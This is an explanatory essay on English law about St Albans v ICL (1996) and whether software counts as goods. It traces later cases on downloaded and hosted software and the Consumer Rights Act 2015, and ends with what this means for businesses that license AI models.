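# St Albans v ICL (1996) and whether AI software counts as goods

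## The faulty council software and what the court decided

In *St Albans City and District Council v ICL* (1996), the English Court of Appeal decided a case about a computer program that miscounted a council's taxpayers. The judges also considered the more general question of whether a buyer who suffers loss from software has different rights if it came on a disc. The question arises because English sale law gives buyers automatic rights over "goods", which in practice means tangible movable things, and a program is only a set of instructions.

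The supplier, International Computers Ltd (ICL), lost the case. The court gave judgment on 26 July 1996, although some databases list a later date. For example, the swarb index entry for *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* lists 14 August.

### The tax and the law behind the dispute

St Albans bought the program to run the community charge, better known as the poll tax, a local tax that began in England in April 1990. Under the government's original proposal, in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Green Paper on Local Government Finance*, each authority would set the charge and every adult resident would pay it. To set it, a council needed to know how much money it had to raise and how many people would pay. A council that overestimated the number of chargepayers would set the charge too low and collect too little.

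The head count also affected how much a district paid to its county council, which raised money by sending each district in its area a demand called a precept. Section 69 of the Local Government Finance Act 1988 (in *Part IV Precepts and Levies*), as it stood in 1991, required the county to divide its general expenses among the districts in proportion to their "relevant population". A district that overstated its population therefore paid part of its neighbours' share of the county's costs.

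An implied term is one that statute or the courts read into a contract although the parties did not write it. For sales of goods, the main implied terms about quality are in section 14 of the *Sale of Goods Act 1979*. Under its original wording, which governed contracts made in 1988, a business seller impliedly promised goods of "merchantable quality", meaning as fit for their usual purposes as a buyer could reasonably expect given the description, the price and the other circumstances. ("Satisfactory quality" replaced this standard in January 1995.) If the buyer made a particular purpose known, the seller also impliedly promised goods reasonably fit for it, unless the buyer did not rely, or could not reasonably rely, on the seller's skill or judgment.

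Alison White, a solicitor who reviewed the case in *Caveat Vendor?* (1997), explained that a seller of goods can break these implied terms even after doing everything that the knowledge of the time allowed, while a supplier of services need only use reasonable skill and care. She also noted that lawyers had never fully settled whether software counted as goods or services.

In an English judgment, only the reasoning that the judges needed to reach their decision binds later courts. Anything else they say about the law is obiter, which later courts often find persuasive but don't have to follow.

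### The contract and the count

St Albans invited tenders in June 1988, when the legislation for the new tax was still going through Parliament. ICL replied on 18 July, offering COMCIS, a community charge system that it was still writing. The tender described all of ICL's local government software except the community charge product as tried and tested, and promised a development team of 70 people. The parties made their contract on 24 December 1988. It consisted of the invitation, the tender and seven other documents, and the trial judge, Scott Baker J, found that it also incorporated ICL's standard conditions of business.

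ICL installed the first release of COMCIS at the end of October 1989. A few days later the government told councils to report their relevant population by 8 December. At a meeting on 29 November, by White's account, ICL's project manager assured the council's staff that they could take the figure, except for students, from a screen in the system. The staff ran the count over the weekend of 2 and 3 December and extracted the total, 97,384.7, on Monday 4 December. The correct figure was 94,418.7, so the program had overstated the population by 2,966, or about 3%.

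ICL had prepared a release of the software, number 2036, to produce these statistics. It never reached St Albans, for reasons that nobody established. Another release, 2037, went onto the council's computer on 4 December, after the staff had taken their figure.

The council had some warning before it set the charge. On 9 February 1990 a scan of the accounts gave a total of 94,757, and a council officer who suspected that something was wrong telephoned ICL. ICL's representative thought the error was in the new figures, and at a meeting on 15 February he promised a further release to correct them. A printout on 26 February also differed from the December return. By then the council had to fix the charge within days, so it used the December figure, which Scott Baker J considered the only practical course.

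### What the overcount cost

The two sides agreed the figures before the trial judge.

| Effect of the overcount | Cost to the council |
|---|---|
| Extra precept paid to Hertfordshire County Council | £1,795,000 |
| Reduced revenue support grant from central government | £14,000 |
| Smaller contribution to a scheme called the "safety net" | (£259,000) |
| Larger receipt from the national pool of business rates | (£865,000) |
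| **Extra net payments** | **£685,000** |
| **Community charge not collected in 1990/91** | **£484,000** |

The brackets mark gains, since the overstated population figure also brought the council some money. The two net losses totalled £1,169,000. On 3 October 1994 Scott Baker J added interest for two years and awarded the council £1,314,846.

ICL's main argument on damages was that the council had ultimately lost nothing, because it had recovered the shortfall from its chargepayers in 1991/92. White reports that ICL was confident enough in this argument to pay only £70,000 into court before the trial, to cover interest on money the council had received late. ICL also argued that any loss fell on the residents, not the council. Nourse LJ, who gave the main judgment in the Court of Appeal, rejected this second argument. He held that a council is not strictly a trustee for its inhabitants,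 but that it administers its funds for their benefit and has the same capacity as a trustee to recover damages on their behalf.

On that basis, he asked, for each sum, whether the chargepayers would be out of pocket without an award. They plainly would be for the £685,000. The council would not have paid that money if the count had been correct, and it could not recover it from the county or anyone else, so the chargepayers would have had to pay money they had never owed.

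He treated the £484,000 differently, and called the question the most important and difficult in the case. Chargepayers should have paid this money in 1990/91 and did pay it a year later. Suppose, with invented figures, that a resident owed £300, but the council asked for £295 and added the missing £5 to the next year's bill. The resident has still paid the full £300 for the first year. If ICL also had to pay the council the £5, residents would receive a bonus. The council had received the money a year late, so it could keep only one year's interest on the £484,000.

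The reasoning depends on treating the chargepayers of the two years as a single body, though some residents must have moved in or out between the bills. That seems a fair approximation for a council acting for its inhabitants in general. White, who criticised much else in the decision, agreed that the original award had let St Albans recover the £484,000 twice. The other two judges, Hirst LJ and Sir Iain Glidewell, agreed with Nourse LJ on both sums. The court therefore allowed ICL's appeal in part and cut the award by £484,000 and the second year's interest on it, leaving the council roughly £800,000.

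### Why ICL was in breach

Scott Baker J had held that ICL had to supply software that would keep a reliable database of the names on the register, count them accurately, and retrieve and display the result. The central issue on appeal was where that obligation came from, and the judges found it in the council's statement of what it needed. Because Parliament had not finished legislating, the council had asked bidders for "a firm commitment to provide a system to cope with all the Statutory Requirements" of the new tax. That statement was part of the contract, so ICL had expressly given the commitment.

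ICL's counsel, Conrad Dehn QC, raised an argument that nobody had made at trial. Both parties knew that COMCIS was unfinished, and ICL had agreed to have a full system working by the end of February 1990, when the council would have to set its charge. He said the council had impliedly agreed to accept the software "bugs and all" until then, unless ICL was negligent. The argument had some support in an earlier Court of Appeal decision, *Saphena Computing v Allied Collection Agencies*, which had recognised that a supplier may have to test and modify software after delivery.

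Nourse LJ gave two reasons for rejecting this argument. A customer does not allow a supplier to deliver software that cannot do the job expected of it at that stage merely by knowing that the system is still in development. ICL had also made a firm commitment in writing, whatever the parties might otherwise have understood. Dehn tried to narrow the commitment by pointing out that the duty to report the population came from amendments made in 1989, after the contract, and not from the 1988 Act. Nourse LJ thought this reading much too narrow. Many of the rules did not yet exist when the parties contracted, and the whole purpose of the clause was to cover the requirements whatever they turned out to be. Once ICL knew of the December return, it had to supply software that would let the council complete it accurately and on time.

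White thought the courts could easily have decided the other way, since later releases corrected the fault, and complained that neither court asked whether St Albans should have had some way to check the count. The complaint has some force for checking procedures in general, but Nourse LJ did consider whether the council should have rerun the count in December or distrusted it in February. He found that nothing had put the council on notice before February, and that it was then entitled to act on ICL's assurances. White also suggested that the ruling required software without defects, but it required only that ICL provide a program that could perform one identified task by a known date. A correction that arrived after the staff had taken the figure was no use for that task.

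### The £100,000 cap

ICL's standard conditions limited its liability for losses of this kind to the lesser of the price of the faulty item and £100,000. If the clause was enforceable, the council would recover less than a tenth of what the trial judge had awarded.

Section 3 of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts control such clauses where one party deals on the other's "written standard terms of business". Dehn argued that a customer who has negotiated over the terms does not "deal" on them. Nourse LJ answered that to deal simply means to make a deal. St Albans had objected to the limit, but the negotiations left ICL's conditions effectively unchanged, and the council contracted on them.

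ICL could then rely on the cap only if it was reasonable. Under section 11 of the Act, the court asks whether the term was fair and reasonable to include, given what the parties knew or should have known when they made the contract. Where a term limits liability to a fixed sum, the court must consider in particular what resources the party relying on it could expect to have to meet the liability, and how far that party could insure against it. As the party relying on the cap, ICL had to prove that it was reasonable.

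ICL failed to prove that its limit on liability was reasonable. Scott Baker J gave four reasons: the parties had unequal bargaining power; ICL had not justified the figure of £100,000, which was small compared with both the potential risk and the actual loss; ICL had worldwide insurance cover of £50 million; and it was better in practice for an international computer company to bear a loss of this size than for a local authority to do so. He acknowledged in ICL's favour that companies and councils should be free to make their own bargains, that St Albans had known what it was signing, that such limits were common in the industry, and that the technology was new. But he thought it reasonable that the party standing to make the profit should carry the risk.

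White found this generous to the council, and her criticism of the bargaining point is hard to dismiss. ICL had told St Albans that changing the terms would mean delay, and that it would allocate the reserved hardware elsewhere if the council did not sign within a week. But the council was short of time partly because it had been slow to start. It also had Coopers & Lybrand advising it on the choice of supplier, and it barely involved its own lawyers. White also doubted the weight the judge put on insurance. The council's loss was purely economic, meaning that it did not result from personal injury or property damage, and a law firm's review of software suppliers' product liability policies had found none that covered such loss.

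The Court of Appeal did not reweigh these factors, because an appeal court interferes with a trial judge's view of reasonableness only if the judge applied a wrong principle or was plainly and obviously wrong. Nourse LJ was not satisfied of either, and added that he believed he would have given the same answer himself. The decision is therefore weak authority for any general rule about caps in software contracts. In the High Court, Toulmin (1999) followed *St Albans* on the meaning of standard terms in *South West Water Services Limited v International Computers Limited* and struck down another set of ICL's limits. But two years later, in *Watford v Sanderson* (published on BAILII), the Court of Appeal upheld a supplier's clause that excluded indirect losses and limited liability for other losses to the contract price. The parties there had equal bargaining power, and the buyer used a similar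 exclusion in its own contracts. *The Rebirth of Limited Liability Clauses?*, a comment published by the Society for Computers and Law, described the two ICL cases as the peak of judicial hostility to such clauses and *Watford* as part of the retreat from it.

The judges did not have to classify software to make any of these rulings. ICL was liable because it had promised in writing a system that would meet the statutory requirements, and section 3 of the 1977 Act applies to a supplier's standard terms whether or not the contract is for goods. Nourse LJ therefore called it "strictly unnecessary" to decide whether the contract also contained an implied term to the same effect. He said he would have held that it did, for the reasons given by Sir Iain Glidewell, who had begun by asking whether software is goods.

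## Sir Iain Glidewell's reasoning on whether software is goods

Sir Iain Glidewell wrote separately on whether the contract would have contained an implied term about quality or fitness if ICL had made no express promise. Argument on that issue had led to a more general question, "Is software goods?", which he set out to answer.

The council's rights might then have depended on whether ICL had supplied goods. If it had, the Sale of Goods Act 1979 would have implied such terms into a sale, and the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 would have implied them into a hire. If it had not, the council would have needed another legal basis for such a term.

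### The disc and the program

Glidewell began with the word "software", which people in court had used for both the tangible disc and the intangible program. He adopted Scott Baker J's description from the trial, in which a program must always be contained in some physical medium, such as paper cards, magnetic tapes or discs. ICL kept the property in the COMCIS program and licensed the council to use it, but first had to record the program on a disc to get it into the council's computer.

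He then turned to section 61 of the 1979 Act and section 18 of the 1982 Act, which both define "goods" as including "all personal chattels other than things in action and money". Personal chattels are, roughly, movable property. A thing in action is property that its owner can assert only by going to court, because there is no object to take possession of. Debts, company shares and copyright are examples. Glidewell thought a disc clearly fell within the definition and a program, by itself, clearly did not.

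He gave no reason for excluding the program, and the point is less obvious than he suggested. The definition does not contain the word "tangible". The copyright in a program is a thing in action, but it is a right over the instructions, not the instructions themselves. *Consumer rights in digital products* (Bradgate, 2010), a study for the UK government, found it unclear where the tangibility requirement came from. The most likely source is the word "chattels". Ken Moon, a New Zealand lawyer writing for the Society for Computers and Law in *Is Software Goods, or even Property?* (2018), points out that legal dictionaries define personal chattels as movable, tangible articles. Glidewell's reading is therefore the conventional one.

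### The repair manual

If a disc is goods and a program is not, a faulty program on a sound disc raises the question of whether the goods are defective. Dehn argued for ICL that they were not, because the disc and the program remained distinct. On that view, a buyer could complain about a scratched disc but not, under the 1979 Act, about a program that did not work.

No English case dealt with the point. The parties had referred the court to *Toby Construction v Computa Bar*, a 1983 decision of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, where the legislation defined goods in similar terms. The case concerned three items of hardware priced at $12,230 and two of software priced at $2,160, according to Svantesson's (2005) case note on *Amlink Technologies Pty Ltd and Australian Trade Commission*. Rogers J held that the sale of the whole system was a sale of goods. Glidewell thought this clearly correct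 but no help, since Rogers J had expressly left open whether software sold by itself was goods. Rogers J had called that question debatable and suggested that law reformers consider legislation to settle it.

Glidewell had also found a reference to *Advent Systems v Unisys*, an American decision that software is a "good", but only in a 1994 article by the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, who described the court as relying on policy arguments. The American judgment contained an analogy close to the one he was about to use. Judge Weis had compared a program to music, which is not a good in itself but becomes a saleable commodity on a compact disc, and to a professor's lecture, which becomes a good when someone transcribes it as a book. These comparisons help to show that a recorded disc is goods, but they do not answer Dehn's argument, because a disc could be goods even if a fault in its contents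 did not count as a fault in the disc.

Sir Iain Glidewell gave the example of buying a manual on repairing a particular make of car, in which an important instruction was wrong and anyone who followed it would probably damage the engine. He considered the instructions an integral part of the manual. The manual, whether a book or a video cassette, would be goods, and the wrong instruction would put the seller in breach of the terms implied by section 14 of the 1979 Act. He could see "no logical reason" to treat a disc carrying a program differently. If a computer manufacturer sold or hired out a disc with a defective program on it, there would prima facie be a breach of the statutory terms.

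This seems a good answer to Dehn. Section 14 concerns whether the thing supplied is fit for its purpose, and people buy a repair manual for its instructions. But Glidewell cited no case in which a court had held a book defective because its contents were wrong. Bradgate, following a leading textbook on the law of sale, called the analogy imperfect. One difference is that the owner of a manual goes back to it for each repair, while the owner of a disc may never need it again after installing the program, so the disc looks more like packaging than a book does.

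### How the program reached the council

The manual analogy did not help St Albans because of how ICL had delivered the program. For many of the releases, an ICL employee had taken a disc to the council's premises and loaded the program into its computer. Glidewell considered it clear that ICL had not sold the defective release, number 2020, and probable that it had not hired it out either. ICL had transferred the program without handing over any tangible object. There had therefore been no transfer of goods, so neither Act implied any term about quality or fitness.

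The council's statutory rights therefore depended on what ICL's employee did with the disc. On Glidewell's reasoning, the 1979 Act would have applied to the same program if ICL had sold the disc to the council and left the council's own staff to load it.

### The term implied by the common law

Glidewell still gave a customer in the council's position some protection. Judges had developed the statutory terms at common law before Parliament enacted them, and had since implied similar terms into other kinds of contract by analogy. Glidewell asked whether a court should do the same for a contract to transfer a program without a disc.

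Sir Iain took the test for implying a term from Lord Pearson's speech in *Trollope & Colls v North West Metropolitan Regional Hospital Board* (1973). A court can imply a term only if it finds that the parties must have intended it to be part of their contract. The term must have gone without saying, so it is not enough that reasonable people would have agreed to it if someone had suggested it.

Glidewell held that a contract to load a program met this test where both parties intended the program to instruct or enable the computer to achieve specified functions. The term was that the program would be reasonably fit for the intended purpose, meaning "reasonably capable of achieving" it. He explained little further, but a supplier who agrees to provide a program for counting taxpayers, and a customer who agrees to pay for it, can hardly both intend that it might be incapable of counting them.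 The argument would be weaker if the parties had never settled what the program was for.

Because the term concerns the program and not the supplier's conduct, a supplier can break it without being negligent. Bradgate cites an earlier example of such liability, *IBA v EMI Electronics and BICC Construction* (1980), which concerned a contract to design and build a radio mast that later collapsed. The House of Lords held that the engineers had impliedly promised both to take reasonable care and to provide a mast reasonably fit for the customer's purpose. A contract can therefore impose strict liability for a result even if it is not a contract for goods.

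Glidewell's implied term was narrower in some respects than the statutory terms. It covered fitness for purpose but not the separate requirement of merchantable quality, and it applied only where the contract contained no express term about quality or fitness and no term to the contrary. That condition might have caused difficulty in this case, because ICL's tender had stated that St Albans "must satisfy themselves" that the equipment and programs were fit for their purpose. Nourse LJ quoted the passage when he set out the contract, but neither judge explained why it did not displace the implied term. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 might have resolved the difficulty, since ICL was trying to use the passage to move a risk to its customer.

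### How much authority the reasoning has

All of this was obiter. An English court can rest a decision on two alternative grounds, and both then bind later courts, but Glidewell did not do this. Although his opening summary mentions the implied term "in the alternative", when he came to the point he wrote only of what he "would hold" if the express terms did not cover the matter. Nourse LJ used the same conditional form.

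The whole Court of Appeal nevertheless supported the fitness term. Nourse LJ adopted Glidewell's reasons for it, and Hirst LJ simply agreed with Nourse LJ. Glidewell's reasons appear to include his view that a program by itself is not goods, since he turned to the common law only after ruling out the statutory terms.

Sir Iain's view about a defective program on a disc carries less authority and is best treated as one judge's considered opinion on a hypothetical case. ICL had not sold or hired out a disc, and the other judges did not need to accept that view to agree with him about the fitness term.

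Commentators have reported the decision in opposite ways. Four months after the judgment, Andersen Legal told clients in *IT Companies And The Case Of St Albans v. ICL* (1996) that "Software is now classified as goods". This fits Glidewell's opinion about a disc that someone buys, but he had said that ICL's own supply to St Albans was not a supply of goods. The bulletin also presented his opinion as the court's holding. Its practical warning was sounder, because under the fitness term a software supplier could not escape liability just by showing reasonable skill and care.

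The Student Lawyer's *Can computer software be classed as goods* starts from the opposite position, that software is not tangible, so a customer who downloads it, or whose supplier loads it from a borrowed disc, has not bought goods. This too is half right. It reflects what Glidewell said about programs, but a general statement that software is not goods would leave out the sale of a disc, which the article treats separately. The barrister Zoe O'Sullivan avoids the problem in *Supply of Software not Sale of Goods* (2018), another article for the Society for Computers and Law, because she gives both halves of his view and calls it obiter. The shorter summaries conflict because they use "software" to mean either the disc or the program, an ambiguity Glidewell had tried to clear up.

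The Student Lawyer also attributes the view that software is not goods to Scott Baker J. However, in the trial judgment, as White quotes it, he did not need to decide the point but said that he would probably hold that software was goods if he had to. Otherwise he could see it only as "something to which no statutory rules applied, thus leaving the recipient unprotected" unless the parties had expressly agreed some protection. He was reasoning from the consequences, and Glidewell's implied common law term of fitness removes much of that concern, so courts have less need to stretch the word "goods".

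### Whether delivery should matter

The obvious objection is that a customer's rights over the same faulty code should not depend on how it arrived. Bradgate compared the rule to telling the buyer of a malt whisky that he has bought a bottle that happens to contain whisky. He also argued that, on Glidewell's analysis, a file sent over the internet is goods on the sender's hard disk, ceases to be goods in transit, and becomes goods again on the recipient's machine. Judge Waksman later likened the mode of delivering software to the choice of rail, sea or air for tangible goods, in a ruling that is quoted in RPC's *Agency* and that the Court of Appeal reversed.

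The example of the travelling file is a little unfair to Glidewell, because he was classifying what a supplier transfers to a customer, not the state of a file at each moment. The whisky comparison is harder to answer, because most customers want the program and care little about the disc.

The law could also remove the inconsistency by giving the buyer of a disc fewer rights, so the inconsistency does not show that every program should count as goods. Moon argues that software is the message, not the medium, and that the law should classify it by what it is and does. He regards it as intangible, so he would not call it goods even on a disc, and he wants a separate legal category for it. One of Bradgate's own examples also suggests that putting software on a disc does not make it goods. He observed that if a gift voucher is not goods, it does not become goods when a shop sells it inside a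 greetings card.

Glidewell's defenders can reply that the distinction comes from the legislation. Parliament attached the statutory terms to goods, and a judge who thinks the word covers only tangible things cannot extend it just because the result is inconvenient. White accepted this, though she thought it unfortunate that a buyer's protection should depend on a physical object. She blamed the Act, which still reflected the concerns of its 1893 predecessor. O'Sullivan likewise argues that new legislation is a better remedy than reinterpreting a statute that predates the internet. The council's contract was also difficult to call a sale of goods because section 2 of the 1979 Act requires a seller to transfer the property in the goods to the buyer, and ICL had kept the property in its program.

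The distinction matters less in practice the closer the common law term comes to the statutory ones. For St Albans it came very close, because the council wanted damages, which a court can award for breach of any contractual term, and had specified in detail what the system was to do.

A consumer stood to lose more. Bradgate, writing about the law in 2010, compared two buyers of the same faulty program, one on a disc and the other by download. The disc buyer could rely on terms that Parliament had classified as "conditions", and so could reject the disc and demand a refund for a short time after the sale, however minor the consequences of the fault. The downloader first had to persuade a court to imply a term at all, and then to show either that it was a condition or that the breach was serious enough to justify ending the contract. The disc buyer could also demand a repair or replacement,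 a right consumers had gained in 2002 that did not cover breaches of common law terms. A trader could not exclude the statutory terms against a consumer, but could exclude the common law term if the exclusion was reasonable.

White saw another weakness in relying on the common law, because Scotland's was different. The 1893 Act had codified English law, and Scots law before the Act had no equivalent concepts of merchantable quality or fitness for purpose. A Scottish court might therefore not imply the term that Glidewell did. At least one large software company, Adobe, used Scots law in its standard terms. White suggested that legislation, perhaps an amendment to the 1979 Act, might be the only way to resolve whether software is goods.

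## How later courts and consumer law treated downloaded software

As suppliers moved from discs to downloads and then to software that customers use online, Sir Iain Glidewell's distinction between a disc and a program left more and more buyers without the statutory terms.

### Southwark v IBM

In *London Borough of Southwark v IBM* (2011), a council again sued a computer company over software. Southwark wanted a central index of the data held in its computer systems, to prevent duplicate and wrong entries. Mondaq's *Software was fit for purpose* recounts that IBM suggested combining its own products and consultancy services with Arcindex, a program made by another company, Orchard. The project petered out and Southwark cancelled it. Akenhead J rejected the council's whole case on liability, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Southwark Council loses £700k software claim against IBM*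 (2011).

Southwark had relied on the statutory terms in the Sale of Goods Act 1979. In the part of the judgment that Legal Guide reproduces, Akenhead J first asked whether property had passed to the council, since there was no sale unless it had. The price of Arcindex was £67,000, and the council received a "perpetual licence". But Orchard kept "title, copyright and all other proprietary rights", restricted who could use the program, and could require the council to return or destroy every copy when the licence ended. Akenhead J concluded that no property had passed, so the Act did not apply.

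That made it unnecessary to decide whether software could be goods, but he gave his opinion anyway. He reasoned that a blank CD is worth very little, but the Act does not exclude things for being cheap. Recording something on it only gives it a particular attribute. A new CD of a Beethoven symphony must be goods, and he saw no difference if the CD held software. He added that the statutory definition lists what goods include, so the category could be wider than personal chattels.

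Akenhead J thought the only authority against him was Glidewell's obiter remark in *St Albans*. The two judges agreed about programs supplied on disc, since Glidewell had reached the same result using his example of a repair manual. They might have disagreed about a program supplied without a disc, because an intangible program might count as goods if goods can be more than personal chattels. However, Akenhead J's examples were all CDs, and he inferred that Southwark had received Arcindex on a CD.

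His ruling on property matters more to software buyers than his opinion on goods. Suppliers commonly license software and keep the title to it, and on his reasoning such a licence may fall outside the Act even if the program arrives on a disc. A buyer could answer that ownership of the disc itself has passed, just as a reader owns a book without owning its copyright. Southwark would have found that hard to argue because Orchard had the right to recall every copy.

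The council would have lost on this point even if the Act had applied, because the contract excluded the statutory terms and Akenhead J considered the exclusion reasonable. The parties had broadly equal bargaining strength, Southwark's lawyers had taken part in a long negotiation, and the contract gave the council other remedies.

### The agent's claim in Computer Associates

The main later test of the distinction was a dispute over a sales agent's compensation. Computer Associates supplied software that banks and other large organisations use to install and update their other programs. It emailed each customer a download link and never supplied a disc. In March 2013 it engaged Scott Dainty's company, The Software Incubator, to promote the software in the UK and Ireland. It ended the agreement that October because the agent had also begun working for another software company, Intigua. The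 High Court later found that Intigua's products did not compete with those of Computer Associates and that the agent had not broken its contract.

The Commercial Agents (Council Directive) Regulations 1993, which implemented a 1986 EU directive, entitle a self-employed agent to compensation when the agency ends. Courts value that compensation by asking what someone would have paid for the agent's prospect of future commission. The Regulations protect only agents who negotiate "the sale or purchase of goods", and neither the Regulations nor the directive defines "sale" or "goods". The Software Incubator claimed £6.1 million under the Regulations, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal determines that electronically supplied Software is not "Goods"* (2018). The company would get no such compensation if downloaded software was not goods.

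In July 2016 Judge Waksman held that the software was goods and that a perpetual licence to use it was a sale. He awarded £475,000 in compensation. Lewis Silkin's *Warning to all principals* notes that he limited his classification to the Regulations, so he was not claiming to reinterpret the 1979 Act.

### The Court of Appeal's reluctant reversal

Computer Associates won its appeal in *Computer Associates UK Ltd v The Software Incubator Ltd* in March 2018. Gloster LJ, who gave the Court of Appeal's main judgment, accepted that the wording of the Regulations did not distinguish tangible from intangible things. She relied instead on how courts had used the word "goods" elsewhere.

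*St Albans* was one of her main authorities, although she acknowledged that its statements about software were obiter. The Court of Appeal had followed the distinction made in *St Albans* when it held in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014) that a company could not claim a possessory lien (a right to keep someone's property until they pay) over an electronic database. She also cited a Scottish case, *Beta v Adobe*, and EU decisions on customs duty and VAT.

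In *Gammasonics v Comrad* (2010), the Supreme Court of New South Wales answered, for downloads, the question that *Toby Construction* had left open. According to Gloster LJ, the judge held that a download was not goods under an Act materially similar to the English one, despite some sympathy with commentators who thought the result unjust to consumers.

Gloster LJ was "somewhat uncomfortable" with her conclusion, which she said seemed artificial in the modern age. Counsel for Computer Associates had accepted that the same software would have been tangible property if a customer had received a backup copy on a disc. The Regulations would protect an agent who sold printed books to a wholesaler, but not one who sold the same wholesaler electronic books. The High Court had also treated gas and electricity as goods under the Regulations, and she agreed that nobody could coherently explain why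 they were more tangible than software.

She nevertheless thought that any change had to come from legislators. In her view, commercial agents' need for protection was not strong enough to justify judges departing from precedent. She also worried that if software counted as goods, customers of an insolvent IT company might claim property rights ahead of its other creditors, and the courts might have to recognise information as property and extend the law of theft.

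The worry about side effects seems the weakest of these reasons. Judge Waksman had interpreted one set of regulations, and a word can have a wider meaning there than in the general law of property. The argument from precedent is stronger, but it applies better to the 1979 Act than to the Regulations. Of the English decisions she used to support the distinction, only *Accentuate v Asigra*, a High Court case, concerned the Regulations, and its remarks on software were brief. The word "goods" in the Regulations came from an EU directive, so the EU's court could give it a different meaning.

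### The EU ruling and the settlement

Three justices heard the agent's appeal on 28 March 2019, according to the UK Supreme Court's page on *Computer Associates (UK) Ltd (Respondent) v The Software Incubator Ltd (Appellant)*. In May they asked the EU Court of Justice whether software supplied electronically is "goods" under the directive, and whether granting a perpetual licence to use a copy is a "sale of goods". The EU court could still answer after Brexit because the justices had referred the questions before the transition period ended on 31 December 2020.

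In *The Software Incubator Ltd v Computer Associates (UK) Ltd* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided both questions for the agent. It defined goods as products that can be valued in money and traded. Software meets that definition whatever medium it is supplied on, and the court considered a download functionally equivalent to a disc.

For the meaning of "sale", the court turned to *UsedSoft v Oracle*, its 2012 decision on when a software company loses control over the resale of a copy. A sale transfers ownership of something in return for payment. A downloaded copy is useless without a licence, so the court treated the download and the licence as a single transaction. It held that ownership of the copy passes if two conditions are met:

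- The customer pays a fee that gives the copyright holder a return corresponding to the economic value of the copy.
- The licence lets the customer use the copy permanently.

This is hard to reconcile with *Southwark*. Computer Associates, like Orchard, had kept title to its software and could require a customer to return or delete it if the agreement ended for a serious breach. Akenhead J had treated similar terms as evidence that no property passed. The EU court looked at the economic substance and found that the supplier had transferred the copy, even though it kept its rights in the program.

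The parties settled before the Supreme Court could apply the ruling, as the High Court noted three years later in *Kompaktwerk GMBH v LivePerson Netherlands B.V*. The ruling still governs the meaning of "sale of goods" in the Regulations, which remained in force after Brexit. Travers Smith's *Why it matters whether software is "goods" or "services"* explains that the Withdrawal Agreement made EU rulings on references of this kind binding on the UK.

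The ruling does not change the 1979 Act. The EU court was interpreting a concept in a directive, and held that its meaning did not depend on national classifications. The 1979 Act is domestic legislation with its own definition, based on "personal chattels". An English judge could find the comparison between a download and a disc persuasive, but would also have to address the authorities that Gloster LJ collected. In her 2018 article for the Society for Computers and Law, O'Sullivan expected courts to apply the Court of Appeal's approach to the 1979 Act, and the EU ruling gives little reason to expect otherwise.

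### Parliament's answer for consumers

By the time of Gloster LJ's judgment, Parliament had already dealt with most of the problem for consumers. The government had promised in 2009 that "the core principles of consumer protection" would apply to digital products, and it commissioned Bradgate's study, *Consumer rights in digital products*, to work out how. Bradgate found no relevant consumer cases and had to rely on disputes between businesses. Few people would pay a lawyer to argue about a computer game, so a retailer could tell a dissatisfied customer that the 1979 Act did not cover software and expect the customer to drop the complaint.

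Bradgate recommended extending the 1979 Act to digital products and giving ministers power to apply it to new technologies as they appeared. He accepted that some provisions would not fit, since a software supplier mainly grants a licence and does not transfer property. New Zealand and Australia similarly included computer software in the definition of goods in their consumer legislation.

Parliament instead created a separate category for digital content in the Consumer Rights Act 2015. The Act confines "goods" to tangible movable items and defines "digital content" as "data which are produced and supplied in digital form". Under sections 34 to 36, a trader who supplies digital content for a price must ensure it is of satisfactory quality, fit for any particular purpose the consumer has made known, and as described. Section 47 stops the trader from excluding these rights. A consumer who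 pays for a faulty download therefore no longer has to show that it counts as goods, or persuade a court to imply a term at common law.

Parliament greatly reduced the inequality between discs and downloads that Bradgate had criticised, but did not remove it. Under section 16, goods that include faulty digital content are themselves faulty, so someone who buys a program on a disc can normally reject it within 30 days and get a refund. Someone who downloads it has a right to repair or replacement and, if that fails, to a price reduction of up to the full price.

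Gloster LJ used the 2015 Act to support her decision. A statute passed in 2015 is poor evidence of what the drafters of a 1986 directive meant by "goods". But the Act is better evidence of English law, because Parliament had considered downloaded software and chosen not to call it goods.

### A business that licenses an AI model

The rights in the 2015 Act belong only to consumers. A business that licenses an AI model must still establish whether it has bought goods, which depends first on whether it receives a copy of the model or uses one on the supplier's servers.

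The closest authority on software used over the internet is the High Court's *Kompaktwerk GMBH v Liveperson Netherlands BV* (2024), another claim under the Regulations. LivePerson sold automatically renewing 12-month subscriptions to a platform that businesses used to chat with visitors to their websites. The software ran on LivePerson's servers, and customers connected to it by adding code to their own sites. LivePerson compared the arrangement to gym membership, with the code as the membership card. Its former agent replied that most customers renewed and treated their licences as effectively unlimited, and that suppliers could escape the Regulations just by hosting their software instead of letting customers download it.

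Christopher Hancock KC, sitting as a High Court judge, found for LivePerson on two grounds. A sale requires the seller to part with its interest permanently, and a 12-month licence that costs more to renew is "akin to a rental". The platform was also a service, since customers only had access to something LivePerson kept on its servers. He gave some weight to LivePerson's employees answering queries for some customers, which would not happen with most AI services. But he reached the same conclusion for customers who used their own staff.

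On this reasoning, a company that pays a subscription to use an AI model on the developer's servers is buying a service. The decision concerned only the Regulations, but Gill and Vickerstaff (2024), in *The return of the great SaaS debate*, expected courts to adopt the same position more generally. That seems right for the 1979 Act, because the EU meaning of "sale of goods" is wider than the English one, and a subscription that falls outside the EU meaning is unlikely to fall within the English one. A service supplier usually need only use reasonable care and skill, a duty that may not help a customer if a carefully built model gives a damaging answer.

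A business that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers is not much better off. If it pays for a perpetual licence, the transaction can be a sale of goods under the Regulations, which helps the developer's sales agent but does not give the customer the quality terms in the 1979 Act. Some developers let anyone download their models for free, and without a price there is no sale under either the Regulations or the Act. A company that buys a machine with a model installed has the best argument that it has bought goods.

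Most business customers will therefore depend on their contracts. O'Sullivan thought losing the statutory terms might matter little in practice, because software contracts generally replace them with express promises that the product will meet its specification. This is more reassuring for a customer that can negotiate a specification than for one that accepts a developer's standard terms. Farrer & Co's *Liability for AI in the supply chain*, published in October 2025, says that the provider of an off-the-shelf AI system probably does not know what the customer will use it for and is likely to have effective exclusions and limits of liability. The more a provider adapts a system to a use the customer has specified, the more likely it is to be liable when the system fails.

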